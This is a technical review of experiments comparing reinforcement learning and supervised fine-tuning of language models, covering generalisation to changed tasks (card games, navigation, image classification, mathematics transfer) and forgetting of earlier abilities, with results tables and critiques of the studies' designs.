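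RL training also used graded feedback on mistakes. In the card game, a correct formula earned 5 points, a legal formula with the wrong total lost 1, a formula with numbers not in the hand lost 2, and other illegal formulas lost 3.

In the image versions, the reward also included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading the cards or failing to detect a landmark. RL improved the model's ability to recognise cards in the paper's experiments, while SFT made it worse. The penalty is a form of visual supervision, although Shin describes the improvement as happening without explicit visual supervision. SFT also had some visual supervision, because its targets list the cards in the picture before giving the formula. The result shows that this reward taught recognition better than these targets did, but not that rewarding correct formulas alone improved it.

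Finally, equal compute did not mean equal amounts of training. For a model with $N$ parameters, Chu and colleagues count $6N$ operations for each token in training and $2N$ for each token processed while collecting outputs. Let $D$ be the number of training tokens after the shared checkpoint, and let $\lambda$ be the number of tokens that RL processes in collection for each token it trains on. Equal compute then requires

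$$6N D_{\text{SFT}} = 6N D_{\text{RL}} + 2N\lambda D_{\text{RL}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\text{SFT}} = \left(1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{3}\right) D_{\text{RL}}$$

They estimate $\lambda$ as 6 for the card game and 5.1 for navigation, so SFT trained on 3 times as many tokens as RL in the card game and 2.7 times as many in navigation. Matching compute therefore puts SFT at a disadvantage, because its performance under the new rules falls as training continues.

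### How the starting checkpoint affects the result

Three failures that Chu and colleagues report limit how far the claim applies. First, SFT did not learn the image card game properly even under the training rule. They tried ten more configurations, with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, and none showed steady improvement beyond a 30% success rate. They suspect that SFT concentrated on the formula's tokens, which outnumber those that identify the cards, but they did not test this. Because SFT did not learn the original task properly, the image-card results are weak evidence of how well it generalises.

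Second, RL on the text card game failed in every run that skipped the initial SFT. The untrained model produced long, unstructured replies, in one case starting to write a Python program, and the verifier could not extract an answer to reward. The successful "RL" arm is therefore SFT followed by RL. In a different setting, Jin and colleagues found that RL without prior SFT can damage other abilities, even though it samples from the current model. After 400 steps of GRPO, Qwen-2.5-7B's score had fallen from 33.9 to 15.2 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety benchmark.

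Third, RL could not rescue a model that had already had too much SFT. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a navigation checkpoint that got less than 1% of steps right under the new rule, performance did not recover. RL trained only on the old rule, so its reward did not favour the new direction words.

Jin and colleagues examined the effect of the starting point in more detail by testing many checkpoints from the SFT run. With the same Llama model on text cards, performance under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while performance under the training rule kept improving. On each of three tasks, they found an SFT checkpoint that did better under the changed conditions than the final RL model. RL mostly recovered the performance lost during later SFT and rarely exceeded the early peak.

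This comparison somewhat favours SFT, because Jin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the changed test. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak, and a developer who doesn't know how the task will change could not choose a checkpoint this way. Still, the comparison shows that a single late SFT checkpoint is a poor measure of what SFT can achieve.

The effect of RL also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In a sweep with Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO on the card game, RL lowered performance under the new rule when it started from the three earliest checkpoints, raised it from checkpoints 400 to 1,100, and lowered it again from 1,200 onwards. For example, performance rose from 14.1% to 19.7% at checkpoint 800 and fell from 14.1% to 7.7% at checkpoint 1,500. Every run used the same algorithm and sampled from the current model, so the choice of starting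 checkpoint could lead to opposite conclusions about whether RL generalises.

Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the balance of rewards, because RL has little to learn from when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In their Llama runs, RL helped when the starting model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. This does not fully explain the Qwen results, in which RL did harm when it started from checkpoints that solved 61% to 68%. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also points to changes in the model's parameters. Its method blends an SFT checkpoint with the original model and resets some neurons to their original values before RL begins. For a moderately trained checkpoint, this raised the average out-of-distribution score after RL from 14.1 to 16.3.

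### What the comparison can attribute to sampling

RL and SFT started from the same checkpoint, so differences in initial ability can't explain the result. Both also trained on the same rule, so RL had no practice with the new card values or direction words. Chu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their whole RL procedure held up better under these changes than continued SFT on expert answers did. On-policy sampling was one part of that procedure, which also included repeated attempts, verifier messages, graded rewards and the freedom to use any correct solution.

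The comparison between SFT and RL with one verification step comes closest to isolating sampling, since it removes the repeated attempts. But the two methods still trained on outputs from different sources, weighted them differently and used different numbers of tokens. SFT might have done as well as one-step RL if its targets had been the starting model's own correct formulas, or it might have declined anyway because those formulas stayed fixed as the model changed. Chu and colleagues did not run Self-SFT to test the first possibility, nor did they train a second model on the recorded outputs and weights of the RL run.

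Without those arms, the design cannot show how much of the gap comes from on-policy sampling, or that the decline is inherent to SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* gives a reason to doubt that it is inherent, because SFT generalised much better when the arms were matched on the number of correct outputs.

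## Rerunning the comparison with different supervised data

If SFT fell behind in the card game because of its training data, better data should close the gap without any change to the loss. Since 2025, several groups have retested SFT after varying the prompts, replacing the solutions, removing some problems or training for longer. SFT then often matches RL on reasoning tests and sometimes beats it. However, many of these changes use information obtained by sampling a model, and few of the studies hold much besides the prompts equal between SFT and RL.

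### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues suspected that their Llama model ignored a new rule because every training prompt had stated the same one, so they retrained it on prompts with several rules. In some prompts, the jack, queen and king all counted as 8 or all counted as 9. In others, they counted as 7, 8 and 9. Separately, the researchers replaced the targets, which had given only the formula, with ones that worked through the problem. To produce these, they trained Qwen3-8B on the game with RL, sampled 16 solutions per prompt from it and kept the correct ones.

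The table gives the percentage of hands that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, formulas only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, formulas, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
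| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied prompts taught the model to follow a new rule only when the rule used familiar numbers. On the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the score rose only to 6%. Training on worked reasoning raised it to 86%, even when every training prompt stated the same rule. On this test, the missing reasoning mattered far more than the unchanging prompt, which Lin and colleagues blamed for much of SFT's failure.

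Varied prompts mattered more in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The test replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with arbitrary symbols. The Llama model solved 21% of these puzzles after SFT on worked reasoning, and 99% when the training prompts had also renamed the moves at random.

The SFT and RL arms still differed in several ways. RL began with ten steps of SFT on the reasoning data, so unlike formula-only SFT, it learned to reason before answering. The reasoning targets came from a model already trained with RL on the same game, so SFT copied what another model had found through on-policy training. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. They report no RL run with varied prompts.

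RL kept a clear lead with five cards on the Llama model, but on Qwen2.5-7B it trailed the best SFT arm by 22% to 29%. In Sokoban, the Llama model solved only 43% of the training puzzles after RL, so SFT's win there is weak evidence about generalisation. The Sokoban reward gave full marks only for the expert's move, so RL lacked its usual freedom to find a different solution.

### The number and difficulty of the training problems

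RL usually trains on more outputs per problem than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, RL drew eight outputs per prompt, while the first SFT dataset had one correct output per prompt. The researchers then gave SFT as many correct outputs for each prompt as the RL run had produced, which brought SFT's general reasoning score to just below RL's. Matching the total number of outputs made their scores comparable, and when the researchers also mixed outputs from different sources, SFT scored higher than RL.

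The researchers used a language model to label the solution methods in the data. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, which the researchers argue help the model generalise. If so, the benefit would come from covering more solution methods. But the SFT arm also took its number of examples per prompt from the RL run, so besides having more data, it weighted the problems partly as RL did.

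Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this weighting is the main reason for RL's advantage. GRPO effectively drops prompts whose outputs are all right or all wrong, so it trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty, whereas SFT trains on every problem, including those far too hard for the model.

To test this, they used versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two tasks. The first was to name the object in a photograph, with 10,000 training images from 100 ImageNet categories. Its OOD tests used artistic renditions of objects (ImageNet-R) and natural photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A). The second was to draw a box around an object described in words, with two OOD tests that used different kinds of descriptions and images.

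Lu and colleagues gave the model a short initial round of SFT on 400 examples, then had it answer every training prompt eight times. They called a prompt easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of examples from each group. On image classification, training the 7-billion-parameter model on either medium or hard examples raised its score on the original test by about 7 points. On ImageNet-R, training on medium examples raised its score by 1.4 points, but training on hard examples lowered it by 14.1.

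They next compared GRPO with SFT on the full dataset and on filtered versions. The table shows average accuracy on the four OOD tests.

| Model | Before this training | SFT, all examples | GRPO, all examples | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| 7B | 59.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 |

The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.1. Filtering therefore more than closed the gap, which was under 2 points to begin with. GRPO's accuracy also fell sharply at some points during training, so a difference of one point could depend on when the run stopped. On the original ImageNet test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% after SFT on medium examples and 90.8% after GRPO, so filtered SFT did not get its OOD advantage over GRPO simply by learning less.

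The filter brings on-policy information back in, because the model's samples decide which of the dataset's labels it trains on. In image classification, the right answer is a single word that has to match the label, so a hard example is one whose target the model rarely produces. Removing hard examples therefore removes unlikely targets, which are also the ones on which SFT takes its largest steps and which REINFORCE would seldom sample. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced much larger gradients than the others. Raising the share of hard examples in the data from zero to 5% lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points.

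The filter worked here without continued sampling. GRPO in effect re-sorts the prompts as the model changes, while Lu and colleagues sorted them once. But the runs lasted only one pass through the data, so RL had little chance to return to a problem that had become easier. Some hard examples may also have been mislabelled or ambiguous, in which case part of the improvement came from cleaning the data.

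Most of these experiments used LoRA. With full fine-tuning on image classification, both GRPO and SFT on medium examples still beat ordinary SFT on ImageNet-R by 10 to 18 points.

### Transfer from mathematics to other tasks

Card games and image labelling are narrow tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model on mathematics improves its performance in other areas. They surveyed released models and ran a controlled experiment, and the two support different conclusions.

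The survey covers more than 20 models that other developers had trained for reasoning. Huan and colleagues divided each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

Models trained with RL consistently scored higher on this index, while SFT models often had negative scores on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. But the released models also differed in size, starting model and training data, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

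The index can also be misleading. One SFT model from the controlled experiment has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for the RL model, although the SFT model's average accuracy on those tasks was lower. Its index is high because its gain in mathematics, the denominator, was small and its score on one planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

In the controlled experiment, both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same mathematics questions. SFT used reasoning written by a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, filtered for correct answers. RL used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over four tests in each group, for the SFT model trained on the teacher's long reasoning.

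| Tests | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives RL's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. SFT also transferred to these tasks, though less than RL did. The difference was striking on non-reasoning tasks, where SFT more than halved the average score. The experiment used the same questions and starting model for both methods, but the solutions came from different sources, and only RL sampled from the model during training.

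Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reran the SFT arm with the same starting model and the same teacher, on 20,480 mathematics questions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 64.2% to 68.9%. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT had lowered the IFEval score from 69.2% to 42.3%.

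The extra passes helped both by repeating examples and by adding training steps. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. If SFT mainly caused memorisation, repeating a small dataset should have made transfer worse. Ren and colleagues did see broad declines on other tasks, but only with a high learning rate that never decreased over 16 passes.

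The two groups may also have scored replies differently. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up information, Huan and colleagues' SFT model fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, while Ren and colleagues' model rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. Even the model that Ren and colleagues trained for a single pass over 20,000 examples scored 75.2%. A score near zero may mean that the scorer could not find an answer in the reply, so formatting could explain part of the collapse on non-reasoning tasks.

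Ren and colleagues also kept the questions the same and changed only the solutions:

| Solutions used for SFT | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Human-written, short, of mixed quality | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B's final summaries only | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B's full reasoning | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

All three datasets are off-policy, but the choice between them changed the programming score by 35 points, more than the 19-point gap between RL and SFT on LiveCodeBench in Huan and colleagues' experiment. A comparison that uses a single SFT dataset can therefore make the difference between the methods look large, small or reversed.

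When Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same questions, with the same batch size and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests and the results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The benefit of long reasoning also depended on the model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse. In the larger models, the same training increased compliance with harmful requests.

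### When the loss on changed tasks appears

Jin and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in the card game, with an early peak. Their Llama model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, so its improvement between then and its peak at checkpoint 140 was probably in arithmetic. Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at checkpoint 120. The loss on held-out hands under the training rule kept falling after the peak, so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen no reason to stop training.

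The data may explain why the results differ from Ren and colleagues'. The card targets are short formulas under one fixed rule, so a model can keep lowering its loss by specialising in that rule. Long solutions to varied mathematics questions are harder to fit and contain habits, such as checking a step, that are useful elsewhere.

A further experiment, by Jin and colleagues, complicates this explanation. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on Open-R1, a public collection of long mathematical reasoning, and tested it on six tasks outside mathematics. The model's average score fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of training. About 85% of that fall came from instruction following, safety and truthfulness, while scores on the three tests of knowledge and reasoning each fell by less than 1.5 points. Continuing SFT on long reasoning past the best checkpoint can evidently damage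 general behaviour while leaving reasoning in other subjects almost intact.

RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then brought the average back to 54.6. The individual scores don't match Jin and colleagues' description of this as recovery of what SFT had lost. Instruction following stayed near its low point, at 52.3 compared with 61.4 earlier, and on two of the knowledge and reasoning tests, RL exceeded the SFT checkpoint with the best average by more than 4 points. The RL stage also used different mathematics problems, so the gain may come partly from new data.

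### Whether familiar targets teach better

The human-written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment were often incomplete, and their style, which a language model would rarely produce, may have made them poor targets even where they were correct. Paraphrasing the solutions helps separate the effects of incompleteness and style, because it changes the wording but keeps most of the content.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares training on human-written and model-written solutions. The human solutions began training with a higher loss, which means the student model had assigned them lower probability. When another model paraphrased the human solutions, students learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals, but a paraphrase can also fill in missing steps, which would improve the solution as well as its style. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 25% on GSM8K, a set of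 school word problems, after training on human solutions. It averaged 48% to 49% after training on solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, with almost no difference between correct and incorrect solutions. On Countdown, though, training on correct solutions gave 34% and training on incorrect ones gave 18%, so familiar wording did not always make up for wrong content.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, held correctness equal. They took questions that nine teacher models had all answered correctly and trained Qwen2.5 students on each teacher's answers. The more accurate teachers did not consistently produce the more accurate students. Hu and colleagues then collected correct answers to mathematics questions from 30 teachers and estimated how costly each answer would be for the student to learn:

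$$S = (1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A^\top\mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is low when the student assigns the answer high probability. The student represents each token internally as a vector, and $\mu_A$ is the average of these vectors over the answer after each is scaled to length 1. The squared length of $\mu_A$ is close to 1 if the vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and smaller if their directions vary. The terms $d_Q$ and $\mu_Q$ are the same quantities for the question, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

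A likely answer can still have a high cost if it is repetitive. With $\lambda = 0$, an answer with $d_A = 0.3$ and $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 = 0.8$ has a cost of 0.072. A less likely but more varied answer, with $d_A = 0.4$ and $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 = 0.3$, has a cost of 0.048, so the method ranks it higher.

This seems to matter in practice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.3 over six tests when it trained on low-cost answers, but only 31.5 when the answers were selected by likelihood alone. On GSM8K the scores were 89.4 and 20.6. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) suggests that this may be because selection by likelihood can favour repetitive text. It also shows that a solution can pass a correctness check and still contain irrelevant text. One solution to a question about painting a wall reached the right fraction and then began discussing spelling, and SFT would have trained the model on all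 of it.

Hu and colleagues' results therefore support choosing answers to suit the student, but not choosing whichever answer the student finds most likely. Their mathematics tests came from the same datasets as the training questions, so they measure learning more than generalisation. The teachers write every answer, but the method rescores the answers with the updated student after each round, so the current model influences which ones it trains on.

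A model's own correct outputs are not always the best targets, which suggests that familiarity isn't all that matters. Lu and colleagues compared these outputs with solutions by GLM-4.5, a much larger model, on school mathematics and science problems with images. Students trained on GLM-4.5's solutions scored slightly higher, at 48.5 against 47.6 for the smaller student and 53.9 against 53.2 for the larger. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, even though R1 comes from a different developer than the student.

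### The case that sampling still mattered

These results show that SFT can generalise when it has suitable data, so its loss does not make generalisation impossible. Sampling may still have contributed to RL's advantage in the original comparison by supplying familiar solutions, several methods per problem and problems of a suitable difficulty. If so, careful curation is another way to obtain the same benefit.

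Curation can also require knowledge that RL did not need. Lin and colleagues varied the value of the face cards because they already knew the test would change it. Lu and colleagues needed samples from the student to find the hard examples, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* needed a completed RL run to get the counts for its matched SFT datasets.

This reply is less persuasive against Ren and colleagues, who used no samples from the student to choose their data. In their experiment, longer training on another model's reasoning was enough to produce broad transfer. The defender can still say that RL might have transferred further with the same computation, which they did not test.

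Isolating the effect of on-policy sampling requires two arms that both train on the model's own outputs and differ only in when they sample them. Lu and colleagues' experiment with school problems comes closest, because it compared GRPO with SFT on the student's own correct solutions, a form of Self-SFT. GRPO scored 0.5 points higher with the smaller model and 0.1 points lower with the larger one. Fresh sampling added almost nothing there, but GRPO also learned from wrong outputs and weighted the problems differently, so even these small differences can't be attributed to sampling alone.

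## Comparing how much each method forgets

The other main claim for on-policy training is that it preserves what a model could already do. To test this, researchers train a model on one task and measure its accuracy on others before and after. Chen and colleagues summarise each run with two numbers:

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{new}}(\theta_T) - a_{\text{new}}(\theta_0) \qquad\quad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[a_j(\theta_0) - a_j(\theta_T)\big]$$

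Here $a_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the trained task, $a_j$ is accuracy on the $j$-th of $M$ other tasks, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ are the parameters before and after training. The drop is positive when the model forgot and negative when its average accuracy on the other tasks rose.

A drop in a model's average score doesn't show which abilities it lost. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools at a high learning rate, and its average score on six other tests fell by 10.7 points. More than three quarters of that loss came from two tests, IFEval (instruction following) and HumanEval (programming), while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.3 points. They found the same pattern on other tasks. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests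 that require a free-form answer and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Some of the forgetting reported in these studies may therefore be a loss of the ability to write a usable answer, with the knowledge still intact.

Shenfeld and colleagues had the same concern, so they also measured how much training changed the model's internal representations. They gave the model random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether it still represented the same paragraphs as similar to each other. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. SFT had evidently changed more than the format of the answers, though changed representations don't necessarily mean that the model lost an ability.

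### Trade-off curves

How much two methods forget can only be compared at the same accuracy on the new task, because a model can forget less by learning less. A model trained with a learning rate of zero, for example, forgets nothing because it learns nothing. A single run of each method will rarely produce matching accuracies.

Suppose three SFT runs with different settings score 60%, 58% and 66% on the new task and 62%, 55% and 50% on the old ones. The second run is worse than the first on both counts, so we can discard it. The other two form a *Pareto frontier*, the set of runs that no other run beats on both measures. If an RL run scores 60% on the new task and 64% on the old ones, the fair comparison is with the first SFT run, because their new-task scores match. RL's advantage on the old tasks is then 2 points. A researcher who compared RL with the SFT run that scored best on the new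 task would have reported an advantage of 14 points.

Shenfeld and colleagues built their curves by training models across a range of settings, keeping those within 2 points of the frontier, and fitting an exponential through them. The settings they list make 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so the search had more chances to find a good compromise for SFT.

One study trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. As RL's accuracy on the new task rose, its accuracy on the benchmarks hardly changed. SFT forgot much more. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark accuracy. In the other two tasks, the drop was moderate at first and then grew quickly as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task.

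A fourth experiment trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The model again retained more of its old skill after RL than after supervised fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to text or to the way language benchmarks score answers.

Both arms used the same prompts, but their outputs came from different models as well as being sampled at different times. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and kept one with the right final answer. GRPO sampled 64 outputs per prompt from the small model itself. The robot's SFT data also came from another model, RT-1, while RL used the robot's own attempts. SFT's steep losses in mathematics could therefore reflect imitating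 R1's reasoning, which a 3-billion-parameter model would seldom write.

### The four-way test

RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong outputs. To find out whether this or on-policy data protects old abilities, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Correct outputs come from | Trains directly against wrong outputs | Forgetting |
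|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 0/1 REINFORCE | The current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | GPT-4o, before training | Yes | High |
| SFT | GPT-4o, before training | No | High |

Given a correct output $y_w$ and a wrong output $y_l$, the version of SimPO in this experiment minimises

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

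where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss becomes small once the correct output is well ahead of the wrong one, so training has little reason to keep pushing the wrong one down. The researchers chose SimPO because simply subtracting the log-probability of wrong outputs made training unstable.

0/1 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. So training against wrong outputs seems unnecessary for low forgetting, and it did not prevent forgetting when the data were off-policy. The SimPO evidence is weaker because its wrong outputs came from an external model. If the student would never have made those mistakes, learning to avoid them may have changed its behaviour little. The test also covers only one task and one model.

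Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is on-policy data. In this experiment, however, the on-policy outputs came from the model in training and were sampled anew at every step, while the off-policy outputs came from GPT-4o and stayed fixed. No arm changed only the source of the outputs or only whether they were refreshed, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

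Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, would have tested whether the source of the outputs is enough to explain the result. If it forgot as little as REINFORCE, the source would be enough. If it forgot as much as ordinary SFT, then either sampling from the current model or the wider range of outputs from repeated sampling would matter.

### Results across model families

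Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or the arithmetic game Countdown, then measured how far its scores fell on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics test (MATH) and two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct solutions generated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the other tests, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

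| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

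In three of the six rows, GRPO both learned more and forgot less than SFT, so unequal gains can't explain why it forgot less there. On Qwen's MMLU run, the two methods' gains were within a point of each other, but SFT forgot 14 points more. The IFEval rows are harder to judge because SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO, which may account for some of its extra forgetting.

The Countdown rows have a different problem. According to Joshi and colleagues, the SFT solutions that Chen and colleagues released for this task contain no reasoning, whereas the RL prompt asked the model to think before answering. SFT on bare equations could easily teach a model to stop explaining itself. Results on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's, support this explanation. Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. The SFT model had probably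 stopped writing normal replies.

#### The KL penalty and the advantage

Two findings give good evidence that GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model is not the main thing protecting old abilities. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found a similar balance of gain and drop everywhere except for the Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues also found low forgetting without a penalty.

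A comparison with plain REINFORCE tested the role of GRPO's group-relative advantage. On MMLU and Countdown, models trained with REINFORCE forgot essentially nothing. In the last row of the table, REINFORCE produced a slightly larger gain than SFT with no drop, while SFT had a drop of 29.2 points.

The IFEval result with Qwen does not support the claim that REINFORCE is as robust as GRPO on every task. REINFORCE lost about half a point on other tasks for every point it gained on IFEval, while SFT lost less than a quarter of a point. This ratio is a crude measure, since forgetting need not grow in proportion to learning. With Llama on Countdown, REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points, which is too little to show much about what it would forget if it gained 60 points, as GRPO did.

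#### Safety tests

Chen and colleagues included safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Two of the five scores averaged to calculate each drop come from these tests, but the paper doesn't report them separately, so the average could hide a loss of safety or exaggerate one.

Joshi and colleagues report separate scores for SFT and an on-policy method called SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning). In SDFT, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that has the demonstration in its prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token. SDFT reduced safety more than SFT in one case and less in another. On WildJailbreak, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.5% before training. After training on chemistry, it scored 18.0% with SFT and 13.4% with SDFT. After training on bar exam questions,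 its score on WildGuardTest, which measures refusal of harmful requests, fell from 77.2% to 65.2% with SFT and to 70.9% with SDFT. GRPO also damaged safety in Jin and colleagues' run without prior SFT.

### The dispute over selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, agree that RL forgets less but give a different reason. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. For each task, they measured how far the final accuracy had dropped from the best accuracy the model had reached since first training on it. The average drop was 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% under SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% under GRPO.

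On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, SFT raised the score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%, so some of GRPO's stability may come from having changed the model less. But GRPO had the higher final average, 60.0% against 54.0%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose slightly while SFT's fell by 16.9 points. SFT on all seven tasks at once lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14.3 points, so training in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

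Lai and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which had little effect on the final average. However, training became unstable on three of the seven tasks, and they restarted it from earlier checkpoints until it converged, which makes the result less clean. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the RL arm also left its average almost unchanged, at 59.4%.

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's lower forgetting to the way it weights its updates. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt whose outputs all earn the same reward, so it isn't trained on problems it has mastered or on those far beyond it, while SFT pushes it towards the given answer in every case. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated, not proven.

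The two rival groups give different accounts of the claim they reject. Chen and colleagues take it to be about a particular advantage estimator and cite their REINFORCE results against it. Shenfeld and colleagues take it to be about learning from negative examples and cite the four-way test. These replies are effective against those two claims but less so against selective updating, which Lai and colleagues' revised version of June 2026 presents as a property of policy-gradient methods in general. 0/1 REINFORCE is also selective, since it makes no update when every sampled output is wrong and its expected update is zero when the model is always right. Lai and colleagues would therefore predict low forgetting under REINFORCE.

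The two explanations partly describe the same mechanism. A problem beyond the model's ability gets zero weight because the model samples its own outputs and none of them succeeds. Only an experiment that has one property without the other can distinguish the explanations, such as SFT on another model's solutions after removing the problems that the student never solves. Lu and colleagues tried this kind of filter and found that it helped on unfamiliar images, but they tested generalisation, not forgetting.

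Lai and colleagues give only weak evidence for the mechanism. They show that RL on hard problems alone eventually lowers training accuracy, but training accuracy doesn't measure forgetting. When they removed the hard problems before RL, the average loss on earlier tasks grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though by their account those problems should have contributed little.

GRPO is also less selective than the argument suggests, because a tenth of their reward depends on format. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong but half are in the right format. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been right. GRPO would stop training on a problem the model cannot solve only once the answers no longer differed in format.

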